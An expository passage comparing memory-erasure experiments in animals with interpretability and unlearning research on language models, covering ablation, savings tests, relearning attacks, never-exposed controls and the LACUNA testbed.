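Different languages share some of a model's internal processing. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used many of the same features for smallness and for opposites in all three, together with features specific to each language. Replacing the shared "opposite" features with "synonym" features changed the answer in each language. In 2026, Cui and colleagues used lesions to separate weights that matter across languages from weights that matter mainly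 for one. Removing a shared feature should affect a fact in every language, while removing an English-only stage may leave the Japanese answer intact. These experiments tested word meanings and general language ability, so a particular fact may not have a store shared across languages.

### Removing sites together

To look for alternatives directly, a researcher can remove sites one at a time and then together. Let L(A) be the drop in the model's score after removing site A, and L(A, B) the drop after removing both A and B. Then

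excess = L(A, B) − L(A) − L(B)

A positive excess suggests that each site can at least partly stand in for the other. If the excess is close to zero, the sites make separate contributions. It can be negative if the sites are steps in one pathway, because removing the first step already disrupts the pathway.

In the following invented example, the score is the number of points by which "Paris" leads "Rome" after the words "The Eiffel Tower is in". The score here is 5.0.

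| Sites removed | Drop in the lead | Sum of single drops | Excess | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | | | Paris |
| B | 0.4 | | | Paris |
| C | 1.5 | | | Paris |
| A and B | 4.2 | 0.7 | 3.5 | Paris |
| A and C | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.0 | Paris |
| B and C | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.0 | Paris |
| A, B and C | 5.7 | 2.2 | 3.5 | Rome |

When the sites are judged one at a time, C looks like the most important, and a researcher might discard A and B as noise. Removing A and B together shows that they are alternatives, even though the answer is still "Paris".

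The score alone can mislead, however. Suppose that two full copies each add 5 points to "Paris" all the time, and "Rome" has 4 points. Removing one copy lowers the score for "Paris" by 5 and removing both lowers it by 10, so the excess is zero, even though either copy alone keeps "Paris" ahead of "Rome". The researcher should therefore record both the score and the answer. A positive excess may also come from self-repair, where the second site makes up for the loss but need not store the fact.

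Pairs are not enough if three sites can replace one another, because every pair will look harmless. But the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers and 4,960 groups of three. Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 attention heads form more than 500,000 pairs and about 178 million groups of three. A workable procedure starts with a shortlist and goes in both directions:

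1. Measure the lead of the correct answer on several wordings, in both directions and in more than one language.
2. Remove each candidate alone, then every pair on the shortlist, and calculate the excess for each question.
3. Remove all the candidates together. If the model still knows the fact, at least one site is missing from the shortlist, and the rejected components are the next place to look.
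4. If the fact disappears, put the candidates back one at a time. Any candidate that restores the answer by itself is a possible copy. If only certain combinations restore it, those sites probably hold different parts.
5. Remove random groups of the same size, and test unrelated facts after every removal.

If the shortlist is long, the researcher can test random groups instead of every pair. Bair and colleagues' equation for attention heads could include an extra term for each pair, but this would require many more tests.

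The random groups in the last step show how much damage comes from removing that many components, regardless of which ones are chosen. If removing 20 chosen heads lowers the lead for the Eiffel Tower by 6 points, and removing 20 random heads lowers it by 5, most of the drop is unrelated to where the model stores that fact.

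## Telling erasure from failed recall

Suppose a researcher has removed every site on the shortlist, and the system no longer shows any sign of the memory. The memory may be gone, or it may still be stored where no ordinary cue can reach it. Asking more questions won't necessarily distinguish these cases, because both can produce the same wrong answers.

### Savings

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found a way round this problem in 1885. In the experiments he described in *Memory*, he learned lists of meaningless syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then learned them again. He usually needed less time than before, even for lists he could no longer recite. Lashley later measured savings of this kind in his rats. As a percentage:

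savings = (L − R) ÷ L × 100%

where L is the practice needed the first time and R the practice needed to relearn. Someone who needs 40 trials to learn a list and 10 to relearn it has a saving of 75%. Ebbinghaus, who was his own only subject, still saved about a fifth of the time after a month.

A positive savings figure can overstate how much of the memory is left, because practice at learning lists makes any list easier. If the same person would now need only 20 trials to learn a new list of equal difficulty, the saving due to memory of the old list is (20 − 10) ÷ 20, or 50%. The fair comparison is with a learner who has the same general experience but has never seen this material. A figure of zero can also mislead, because an animal that has lost the ability to learn will show no savings even if the memory is still stored. This could be why Thompson's rabbits never relearned to blink after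 damage to the interpositus nucleus.

Researchers who study fear use other checks. If an experimenter keeps playing a tone without the shock that used to follow it, a rat gradually stops freezing, which psychologists call extinction. In *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) list three signs that the original memory has survived. The fear may come back after a delay, after a new encounter with something frightening, or when the rat returns to the place where it learned the fear. The usual explanation is that extinction creates a second memory that suppresses the first. In one set of experiments, rats that went through extinction within an hour of learning showed almost none of these signs, and Guo, Wang and colleagues count this as erasure. Using all three tests gives better evidence than using one, but they only cover the cues that the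 experimenters tried.

### Lost memories that came back under light

Tagging lets an experimenter activate the cells directly, without the cues. *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia* (Ryan, Roy and colleagues, 2015) used tagging to study a well-known kind of memory loss. A new memory takes some hours to stabilise, and an animal given a drug that blocks protein synthesis during that time later seems to have forgotten it. Many researchers had concluded that the lasting trace never formed.

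The team tagged dentate gyrus cells while mice received shocks in a box. Immediately afterwards, eight mice got the protein-blocking drug anisomycin and ten got salt water. The next day, the drugged mice froze much less than the others in the same box. A day later, in a different box, shining light on the tagged cells made both groups freeze equally. On the third day, the drugged mice still froze less than normal in the original box. Light did not cause freezing in mice that had explored the box without shocks, whether or not they had received the drug.

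Ryan and colleagues also found that in undrugged mice, tagged cells had stronger incoming synapses than their neighbours and more spines, the tiny outgrowths on which a cell receives many of its signals. In drugged mice, tagged cells showed neither difference. But tagged cells in the dentate gyrus still connected preferentially to tagged cells in CA3, the next stage of the hippocampus. Ryan and colleagues proposed that the pattern of connections stores the memory, while strong synapses help natural cues reach it. In *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia*, Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2017) could still reactivate these silent engrams with light at least eight days after training.

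In *Memory retrieval by activating engram cells in mouse models*, Roy, Arons and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern in mice with genes linked to Alzheimer's disease. At seven months old, these mice remembered a shock after an hour but not after a day. Shining light on tagged dentate gyrus cells made them freeze as much as healthy mice, but even repeated sessions did not help them remember the shock when they returned to the original box.

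Next, the team used rapid pulses of light to repair the connection between cue and cells. The pulses strengthened the inputs from tagged cells in the entorhinal cortex and brought the number of spines back to normal. The mice then froze in the original box without light during the test. Strengthening a much wider set of inputs did not work, and killing the tagged dentate gyrus cells after the repair reduced freezing again. A researcher at RIKEN objects on Alzforum that these mice do not model early Alzheimer's disease. The objection matters for treating patients, but before the repair the mice still had a memory that ordinary cues could not retrieve.

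Mice can forget what they learned in infancy without any drug or disease. Those trained at 17 days old freeze as much as adults the next day, but hardly at all a month later. In *Recovery of "Lost" Infant Memories in Mice*, Guskjolen, Kenney and colleagues (2018) tagged cells during the infant training and used light to activate the tagged cells in the dentate gyrus 15, 30 or 90 days later. The mice froze after all three delays. Light had no effect in mice without tags, or in mice whose cells were tagged in the home cage or a harmless box.

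The most recent of these experiments tested mice's memories of other mice. A mouse normally spends more time with a stranger than with a cagemate, but loses this preference once it knows the stranger. Sarma, Paraciani and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation*, kept mice awake for six hours after they met a stranger. The next day, the mice treated that animal as a stranger again. Mice treated it as familiar if their tagged dentate gyrus cells received light shortly before the test, but not if the tag was unresponsive to light.

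Roflumilast, an approved drug that slows the breakdown of a signalling molecule in cells, had the same effect when mice received it half an hour before the test. It still worked five days after the meeting.

### What the light may have added

The mice behaved as if they remembered, but the light may have supplied something the natural trace had lost. The light makes the chosen cells fire together, perhaps strongly enough to overcome weak connections. It also depends on the tag, which is the experimenter's record of which cells were active during training. That record would survive even if the brain could no longer select those cells itself.

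This objection does not explain everything. The tag in the dentate gyrus only marks cells and holds no information about shocks. Light on cells tagged in a harmless box caused no freezing, so in the shocked mice some learned link between the tagged cells and fear must have survived anisomycin. These mice may have lost the link between the sight and smell of the box and those cells. If remembering the box includes recognising it, part of the memory was missing, and "failed recall" describes the same damage as "partial loss".

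The roflumilast result is harder to explain by saying that the treatment supplied the memory. A drug injected into the whole body carries no information about which mouse the animal met, so if the drug restored recognition, the brain must have kept that information. This argument assumes that roflumilast does not simply reduce interest in strangers, because in this test a mouse that has lost interest looks the same as one that remembers.

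Sarma and colleagues accept that light may strengthen the weakened connections. In another of their experiments, mice received light three days after the meeting and recognised the other animal two days later without further stimulation. The light had therefore made a lasting change, so the later test measured a changed brain.

Adding new shocks makes the result even harder to interpret. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, Power, Stewart and colleagues (2023) used light to activate cells that had represented box A when the mice were infants, while shocking the mice, now adults, in another box. The mice later froze in box A without the light. Power and colleagues describe this as permanently reinstating a lost infant memory. But because the shocks were new, the experiment doesn't show that an old fear survived. It shows that the representation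 of the box survived and that the box's natural cues could activate it again.

Freezing is also a poor measure of how much detail has come back. In a passage quoted by The Neuroscience Blog (2018), Guskjolen and colleagues call the recovered infant engram "qualitatively different (and likely impoverished)" compared with an adult one.

### When the light fails as well

Light can help tell erasure from failed recall only if it sometimes fails to bring a memory back, and experiments from one South Korean laboratory show that it can fail. In January 2026, Asia Business Daily's *IBS Identifies Synaptic Strengthening Between Engram Cells as a Key Condition* reported that connections between engram cells determine whether a mouse can recall a memory. The paper behind it, *Protein Synthesis Blockade Prevents Fear Memory Reactivation*, compared one injection of anisomycin with four injections over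 six hours, and counted the synapses between engram cells in CA1 and the amygdala. In April, *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall* (Kim, Hong and Kaang, 2026) combined anisomycin with a second drug that blocks protein synthesis.

| Treatment after training | Recall in the original box | Recall under light | Synapses between engram cells |
|---|---|---|---|
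| No drug | Normal | Yes | More numerous and larger after learning |
| Anisomycin once | Impaired | Yes | Number not significantly reduced, but smaller |
| Anisomycin four times | Impaired | No | Fewer and smaller |
| Anisomycin and a second drug | Impaired | No | Not measured |

The second row repeats Ryan and colleagues' result, and the next two show its limits. A single dose may have left enough of the trace for light to activate, and a fuller block too little. When neither the box nor the light makes a mouse freeze, the simplest explanation is that much of the memory never formed, although the newspaper presents all this as a finding about recall.

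The evidence that synapses explain the difference is correlational. Tagging cells also requires new proteins, so a strong enough block on protein synthesis could leave fewer cells for the light to activate. Ryan and colleagues counted the tagged cells and found that their dose of anisomycin did not reduce their number.

Two other studies connect failed recall with changes at synapses. *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression* (2024) found fewer and smaller spines on engram cells after mice had forgotten an object. The Canadian Association for Neuroscience's *Brain Star Award feature* describes a 2026 study by Sungmo Park and others that attributes silent engrams to disrupted connections. A memory may therefore be partly erased and partly inaccessible, with no sharp boundary between the two.

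### A forgotten smell

Starr reported in *Ghosts of 'Forgotten' Memories May Linger in The Brain, Study Suggests* (August 2026) that reminders had revived fruit flies' memories that seemed lost. The research appears in *Creating true and false memories from forgotten information in Drosophila* (Yang, Zattera and colleagues, 2026). The flies smelled one odour for a minute while receiving 12 electric shocks, then a second odour without shocks. At first they avoided the odour paired with shocks, but 24 hours later they no longer did.

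Yang and colleagues then put the flies back in the training chamber and gave them the odour they had been shocked with three times, without shocks. The flies avoided it again as strongly as they had at first. Flies that had smelled both odours without any shocks did not start to avoid it after the same reminders. Retraining too weak to teach an untrained fly also restored the avoidance, which is an example of savings. Reminders could still restore the avoidance a week after training.

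Recordings suggested that the memory had moved to different neurons. After training, neurons that normally make a fly approach an odour responded less to the odour that had been paired with shocks. That change disappeared within two hours. By six hours, a different pair of neurons, which don't normally steer the fly, responded less to that odour. After the reminders, the first change was back and the second had gone.

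Two further results show how a recovery test can mislead. When Yang and colleagues blocked the second pair of neurons while untrained flies smelled an odour, the flies later avoided that odour. Imitating a silent trace had created a memory, and the same worry applies to using light in mice. When trained flies received the harmless odour as their reminder, they began to avoid it. A fly that avoids an odour after a reminder has therefore kept something from its training, but it may not remember that this particular odour came with shocks.

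Evidence in people is much weaker. Reviewers of the brain-imaging study *Neural Traces of Forgotten Memories Persist in Humans and are Behaviorally Relevant* call its evidence preliminary, partly because some important results from the hippocampus differed between its two types of scan.

### How a model learns to stop answering

Someone who wants a language model to unlearn something usually prepares two sets of text. The forget set contains the knowledge to remove, and the retain set contains examples of what the model should keep.

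Gradient-based methods reverse ordinary training. In ordinary training, each step changes the weights to reduce a loss, which is −log p for a piece of text to which the model gives probability p. Unlearning raises that loss on the forget set and usually keeps it low on the retain set. In one common version, the developer trains the model to minimise

(loss on the retain set) − λ × (loss on the forget set)

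where λ sets the balance between the two. The loss on the forget set has no upper limit. It is 2.3 when the model gives the old answer a probability of 0.1, 4.6 at 0.01 and 6.9 at 0.001. Training can always gain by pushing further, so it can wreck the model if it goes on too long.

Preference-based methods come from a way of training models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For unlearning, the old answer becomes the rejected one, and the developer may offer "I don't know" as the preferred one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, use only the rejected answer and compare its current probability, p, with its probability before unlearning, p₀. Relative to the gradient-based method, the strength of each push is

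2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β), where r = p ÷ p₀

and β is a setting. If β is 1, the strength starts at 1, falls to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. The push fades as the old answer disappears, which makes it less likely to ruin the model.

Both kinds of method score only the probabilities that the model gives to text. A model that has lost the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris can get the same score as one that keeps the link but suppresses the answer, so the objective does not favour erasure over suppression. The result may therefore resemble extinction in a rat, where new learning hides the old response.

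### What returns after further training

One way to check whether knowledge has been erased is to examine the weights. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* found that unlearning methods barely change the vectors that encode a concept. It also found that ablating those vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts. These results are good evidence that the vectors still mattered after ordinary unlearning. Examining the weights this way only works for concepts whose vectors have already been found, so it could miss other copies of the knowledge.

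A relearning test doesn't require knowing where in the weights a fact is stored. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) split the facts a model was supposed to have lost into two groups, chosen so that the second could not be inferred from the first. They trained the model further on the first group and tested it on the second. For knowledge from the model's original training, this recovered 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning. The unlearning methods date from 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about newer ones. The design is still useful because the further training did not contain the recovered answers.

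Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They found that further training on a small amount of text only loosely related to the removed material could reverse much of the unlearning. In one case, a model that had apparently lost the text of the Harry Potter books recited passages again after training on general information about the series. Such information does not contain those passages word for word, so the model must have kept them.

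A model can recover unlearned facts without being retaught them. Suppose that its stored knowledge adds 6 points to the right answer for each of 200 facts, and that the best wrong answer always has 1 point. Unlearning leaves the stored knowledge intact but adds a single suppressing effect that takes 8 points from all 200 right answers. Each now scores −2, so the model gets them all wrong. If further training on 100 of the facts weakens the shared effect from 8 points to 2, the right answers to the other 100 rise to 4 points and the model gets them right again. A model that had never learned the facts would lack the 6 points, so weakening the effect would not bring its other 100 right answers above the wrong ones.

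Further training can itself improve a model's test results, just as stimulating a mouse's neurons with light can itself change the mouse's behavior. The training may teach the model the format of the test or make it more willing to guess. If the tested facts follow a pattern, the model may also learn to infer them. Testing on facts left out of the training avoids teaching the answers directly, but measuring the other gains requires giving the same training to a model that never had the knowledge.

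### The never-exposed control

A developer can make two language models that are nearly identical except for one piece of knowledge, which neuroscientists cannot do with mice and memories. The developer trains a second model from the same starting weights on the same text in the same order, leaving out only the target material. Training this second model on the target material then shows how quickly a model that lacks only that knowledge can learn it. The second model should first go through the unlearning procedure too, just as control animals have sham operations, because the procedure may change how easily a model learns.

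In an invented example, a developer has 200 facts from a private family archive. The developer trains each model further on 100 of them and tests it on the other 100 with four-choice questions. In a separate test on fresh copies of the models, the developer counts the training steps needed to learn the 100 tested facts.

| Model | Correct before further training | Correct after training on the other facts | Steps to learn the tested facts |
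|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 92% | Already knows them |
| Unlearned with method A | 26% | 78% | 8 |
| Unlearned with method B | 25% | 29% | 39 |
| Never exposed | 25% | 28% | 40 |

Before further training, both methods seem to have worked, since guessing alone would give 25%. The share of the lost knowledge that comes back is

recovery = (treated − never exposed) ÷ (original − never exposed)

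with all three scores taken after further training. For method A this is (78 − 28) ÷ (92 − 28), or 78%. For method B it is 1 ÷ 64, or about 2%.

The last column gives savings. Suppose that the original model needed 400 steps to learn these facts early in its training. Ebbinghaus's formula would then give a saving of 98% for method A and 90% for method B, and both would look like failures. But the never-exposed model also needs only 40 steps, because a model that already knows a great deal about language and families picks up new facts quickly. Measured against that model, the savings are

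method A: (40 − 8) ÷ 40 = 80%

method B: (40 − 39) ÷ 40 = 2.5%

One step is too small a difference to mean much. If the developer trained five never-exposed models and they needed 36, 38, 40, 41 and 45 steps, method B's result would fall well inside the normal range. Removal is complete only if the treated model relearns no faster than never-exposed models learn.

Passing this test is necessary but does not prove that the knowledge is gone. An unlearning method could make the weights resist further training while leaving the knowledge in place, just as a rabbit that cannot learn shows no savings. The developer should therefore teach each model some unrelated new facts as well. If the treated model needs 80 steps to learn them and the never-exposed model needs 40, slow relearning of the archive is not evidence that the archive was erased. Other kinds of further training are also worth trying,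 because one kind may bring back knowledge that another does not.

Developers can rarely afford to retrain a large model just to leave out one archive, and they may not be able to find every copy or paraphrase of it in the training text. A cheaper method is to teach a finished model invented facts and keep a copy from before that training as the control. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an unlearning benchmark, supplies invented authors for such tests, and *LACUNA* also fixes which weights learn the new material. But Deeb and Roger found signs that knowledge added late is harder to recover after unlearning than knowledge from a model's original training. A method that passes tests with invented authors may therefore still fail on a real archive.

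A developer without a never-exposed model can instead compare relearning the removed facts with learning invented ones, much as someone could compare relearning an old list with learning a new one. The developer writes invented facts of the same form and difficulty as the removed ones, then trains a separate copy of the treated model on each set. If the removed facts take 8 steps to learn and the invented ones take 40, some of the removed knowledge probably remains. This comparison is less exact because true facts may fit better with the model's other knowledge, which could make them easier to learn even if the model had never seen them.

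## Using systems in which the storage site is known or chosen in advance

Comparing a model with one that was never exposed to the knowledge can show whether the knowledge is gone, but not whether the search beforehand found the right weights. To check a search method, researchers need a system whose storage site they already know. They can use a machine that engineers designed and fully understand. They can also cause a new memory to be stored in cells or weights they choose, then test whether the usual methods find it there and whether removing it works.

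### Lesions in a computer chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a 1970s computer chip the way neuroscientists study a laboratory animal. The chip, the MOS 6502, ran the Apple I and an early Atari games console. It has 3,510 transistors, the switches that make up its circuits, and a detailed simulation let the researchers record or disable any of them. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

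Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the three games, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. Communications of the ACM reports that about 200 more each stopped two games when disabled, and 186 stopped only one. By the usual logic of a lesion study, some of those 186 would count as specific to Donkey Kong.

The chip has no transistors dedicated to Donkey Kong. Its transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Suppose that Donkey Kong adds two large numbers while it starts up, and the other two games add only small ones. A transistor that handles the largest digit would then be necessary only for Donkey Kong among the three games, but a fourth game that also adds large numbers would need it too. The chip reads each game's instructions one at a time from a separate cartridge, so none of these transistors store a game. The lesions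 showed which transistors must work for a game to start. A researcher who took them as evidence of where Donkey Kong is stored would have searched the chip instead of the cartridge.

Recording activity was no more reliable. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose switching closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the five they present as examples had no direct role in setting that brightness.

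Lesions can find a specialised part if there is one. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes a fictional neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer. All the computers with no picture have damaged video cards, so she correctly concludes that a computer needs its video card to display anything, though she still doesn't know how the card works.

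Critics said that a chip is too unlike a brain for the comparison to mean much. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski points out that brains have spare circuits and that learning changes their hardware, whereas a chip stays the same whatever program it runs. Jonas agreed in part in an online discussion, *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), saying that the chip has nothing like an animal's ability to recover from a lesion. But spare circuits and recovery make lesions harder to interpret, so these differences don't make the method more reliable in brains. A language model stores what it has learned in the same parts that do the computing, as a brain does, but like the chip it does not heal after an ablation.

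A better objection is that Jonas and Kording tested crude versions of the methods. They admit that they might have learned more from the lesions if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of starting a whole game. Benster notes in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that they never tried stimulation. Someone who could set the inputs of a small circuit and read its output would soon recognise an adder. Michael Lewicki, a researcher at Case Western Reserve University, told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure does not mean a whole field would fail after decades of building specialised tools.

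Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, thinks artificial networks are a better test than a chip, because they are more like brains and researchers can still record and change everything in them. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, ran such a test on a small network that plays an arcade game. Lesioning one element at a time gave biased results, and lesioning several at once revealed contributions that the single lesions missed.

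Lindsay also warns that researchers who know what they should find may credit the method with a result that came from their own knowledge. She would rather use a method's finding to predict the outcome of a new experiment. When the test is about location, a simpler precaution is not to tell the searchers where the site is until they have named one.

### Choosing the neurons before the memory forms

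In one of the clearest cases of erasing a memory in an animal, researchers chose the site in advance. They worked on the lateral amygdala, which earlier studies had linked to the fear of a tone. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2013) explains that about 70% of its neurons are thought to receive the relevant signals when a mouse learns this fear, but only about a quarter change as a result. Jin-Hee Han, Sheena Josselyn and others suspected that a protein called CREB helps determine which neurons change. CREB switches on other genes and makes a neuron fire more easily.

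In 2007 they used a virus to raise CREB in 10–20% of these neurons, then paired a tone with a shock. They identified the neurons active during training or recall by looking for Arc, a gene that neural activity switches on. Neurons with extra CREB were about three times as likely as their neighbours to be active in normal mice, and about ten times as likely in mice bred to lack most of their own CREB. Neurons given a version of CREB that blocks its normal function were about one-twelfth as likely as their neighbours to be active. Extra CREB did not switch on Arc without training, so the difference in Arc was not simply a direct effect of the virus.

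The team could now influence where a memory would form. In 2009 they used a virus that raised CREB and also made the same neurons vulnerable to diphtheria toxin. Three days after injecting the virus, they taught the mice to fear a tone. They checked that the mice remembered, then gave them the toxin, which killed the chosen neurons. Two days later the mice froze very little when they heard the tone. They still froze very little after 5 and 12 days, and the fear did not come back in different surroundings.

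Several control experiments tested other explanations for the loss.

| Control | Result | Explanation tested |
|---|---|---|
| Kill a similar share of random neurons | Memory intact | Losing that many neurons destroys any memory |
| Kill the chosen neurons before training | Normal learning | The amygdala cannot work without them |
| Form a memory before raising CREB, then kill the neurons | Older memory intact | The mice lose all their fear memories |
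| Train the mice again after the loss | They learn | The damage prevents new learning |
| Raise CREB in some neurons but kill random ones | Memory intact | Extra CREB makes the whole network fragile |

These controls are unusually thorough, and they show that the loss was specific to one memory. *Selective Erasure of a Fear Memory* (2009), the paper that reported the experiment, also suggests that the memory was permanently erased. That is harder to establish, because nobody can switch dead neurons back on to check whether the memory is still there. *The first two decades of CREB-memory research* describes a similar experiment in which Yu Zhou and others temporarily silenced the chosen neurons instead of killing them. Recall was poor while the neurons were silent but normal without the silencing drug.

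The killed neurons probably held only part of the trace. Suppose that 15% of the neurons had extra CREB, and that each was three times as likely as its neighbours to join the trace, as in the normal mice of 2007. The share of the trace in those neurons would be

(0.15 × 3) ÷ (0.15 × 3 + 0.85 × 1) ≈ 35%

Killing them would remove about a third of the trace, whereas killing a random 15% would remove 15% of it. On this rough estimate, losing a third of the trace was enough to abolish freezing. The surviving two-thirds of its cells may have been useless without the others, but their survival is a reason to test for savings.

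The researchers also influenced where the memory would form instead of finding one that had formed naturally, and this changed the memory a little. *CREB regulates spine density of lateral amygdala neurons* reports that raising CREB in only 8–10% of these neurons made the fear stronger. Josselyn and Tonegawa note that later studies got comparable results by silencing or killing neurons that researchers had only tagged during learning. So influencing where a memory forms is probably not essential for removing it, although it made the first demonstration much cleaner.

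### Personal data in chosen weights

Researchers can control where a language model stores knowledge more strictly than CREB controls where a brain stores a memory, by letting a piece of text change only certain weights. Chang, Thomason and Jia did this in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2024). They chose a small share of the neurons in each layer, trained only those neurons' weights until the model could recite a passage, and tested whether five localization methods could find those neurons. In a second test, they used passages the model had memorized during its original training. Nobody knew where the model stored these, so they ablated the neurons that each method picked and checked whether the model could still recite the passage.

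All five methods had some success finding the right neurons, and their rankings were consistent across the two tests. This is modest evidence that results from planted text also apply to naturally learned text. But even the better methods picked neurons that were also involved in other memorized passages. Chang and colleagues did not use their planted passages to test unlearning.

*LACUNA*, a testbed from July 2026, planted the personal details of 1,200 invented people in two models, one with 1 billion weights and one with 7 billion.

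1. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights available for masking. These exclude the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two layers of the model. No weight belonged to more than one group.
2. They continued the models' training on a mixture of ordinary text, text about the invented people, and questions and answers about them. Anything about a person could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weight.
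3. They trained the last two layers to answer questions about personal details, using 150 of the people as examples.
4. From the remaining people, they kept only those whose details the model could now give. Three groups supplied the people to forget and three supplied the people to retain.

The tests cover email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, with 100 people to forget and 100 to retain for each. Five per cent of the weights per group was close to the smallest share that worked. With 1% or 2%, neither model memorized enough details to be useful.

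An unlearning method then tries to remove the details without being told where they are. Since the testbed's creators know which weights store them, they can measure localization precision, which is how well the weights a method changes match the weights that store the target knowledge:

precision = probability that a random storing weight ranks above a random non-storing weight

Weights can be ranked by how much a method changes them. Suppose that a method changes two storing weights by 6 and 2, and three non-storing weights by 1, 3 and 4. The change of 6 is larger than all three non-storing changes, and the change of 2 is larger than only one. The storing weight ranks higher in four of the six pairs, so the precision is 0.67. A method that changed weights at random would score about 0.5.

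*LACUNA* also tries other rankings, such as by how far a method reversed the change that planted the details, and reports whichever gives the highest score, so the published figures are generous. These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model. Recall is the share of the correct answer's tokens that the model predicts.

| Method | Recall of details to forget | Recall of details to retain | Localization precision |
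|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100.0% | 0.915 |

AlphaEdit is the editing method described earlier. MemFlex uses gradients to choose parts of the model where the details to forget and those to retain require different changes. SimNPO, a simplified version of Negative Preference Optimization, can change any weight. OracleGrad uses the basic gradient-based method described earlier, but *LACUNA* restricts it to the weights that store the target details.

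SimNPO's score means that a storing weight ranked higher in 515 of every 1,000 pairs, when chance would give 500. Its scores ranged from 0.512 to 0.516 across both models and all four kinds of detail. This small advantage over chance may not be specific to the details SimNPO was removing, because its score went up every time the weights that store the retained people's details were also counted as correct.

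OracleGrad's high precision is expected because it could not change non-storing weights. Its precision can still fall below 1 if it leaves some storing weights unchanged. For example, if it changed 83% of the storing weights and left the other 17% tied at zero with the non-storing weights, its precision would be 0.83 + 0.17 ÷ 2, or 0.915.

To test whether the forgotten details could be recovered, the testbed's creators trained each model further on personal details of other people, in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They then asked for each forgotten detail 200 times and counted the people whose details appeared at least once. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a great deal, SimNPO leaked less, and OracleGrad leaked least. In the larger model, MemFlex and OracleGrad had the same recall before this attack, at 1.6% for the addresses to forget and 100% for the details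 to retain. But MemFlex leaked more addresses, so the recall scores had not reflected a difference in how much information was left.

Precise removal also did less damage. SimNPO lowered the larger model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 25 to 31 percentage points, while OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5. Neither method lowered the smaller model's score by more than three points.

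However, a method can resist this attack without high precision. SimNPO resisted it as well as OracleGrad did for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, although its precision was no better there, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the larger model. The larger model generally leaked much less than the smaller one, but it is unclear whether it had lost more of the information or the attack was too weak for it. SimNPO and OracleGrad also tended to leak the same people's details, so some details may be harder to remove.

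Another weakness of the recall scores is that the forget set and the retain set always contain different kinds of detail. The sets were designed this way because some methods did badly in early trials when both contained the same kind. In a test on email addresses, none of the retained answers is an email address, so a method that made the model stop giving anyone's address would look as if it had removed only the chosen people's. Further training on other people's details could then make the model give addresses again, including the chosen ones.

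### Does knowing the location help?

Earlier results suggested that knowing where a model stores knowledge does not help in editing or removing it. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit, and Lee and colleagues found no clear benefit from applying unlearning to the vectors that had learned the answers.

One explanation is that the locations in such studies were wrong. This could explain the failure of causal tracing, and it fits the near-chance precision of the methods in *LACUNA*. But it can't explain the results of Lee and colleagues' experiment with planted answers, because they had chosen the location themselves.

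That experiment may still be consistent with *LACUNA*. Lee and colleagues measured what the model forgot and retained, but did not test what further training would bring back. On similar measures in *LACUNA*, SimNPO, despite its poor precision, comes fairly close to OracleGrad. Editing the right location has its clearest advantage later, when someone tries to recover the email addresses. The location may therefore matter little for changing an answer but a good deal for keeping the old one from coming back.

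The other explanation is that planted knowledge is unusually easy to isolate. *LACUNA*'s training mixture contained 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text and 3.4 billion tokens about the invented people, or about 2.8 million tokens per person. Few private individuals have nearly that much written about them. The masks also forced each group's details into separate weights, which ordinary training does not do. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) found in controlled experiments that when a model memorizes natural-sounding text, the memory becomes entangled with its general language ability and is hard to remove afterwards. Subtracting the right weights from such a model could therefore do far more damage than it did in *LACUNA*.

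*LACUNA* also acknowledges that finding knowledge may not always be realistic, and that ordinary models, in which every weight can take part in every answer, may not store knowledge in a very localized way. Even its known site is large, since the masks for three groups cover 15% of the available weights, or roughly a billion randomly scattered weights in the bigger model. Nobody could give OracleGrad a comparable map of a model that learned its facts in the ordinary way.

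OracleGrad and SimNPO differ in their training objectives as well as in the weights they may change, so some of OracleGrad's advantage could come from its objective. A direct test would train with OracleGrad's objective twice, once in the correct 15% of the weights and once in a random, incorrect 15%, and then attack both models. If both leaked the same amount, knowing the location would not have helped.

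### Confining knowledge during training

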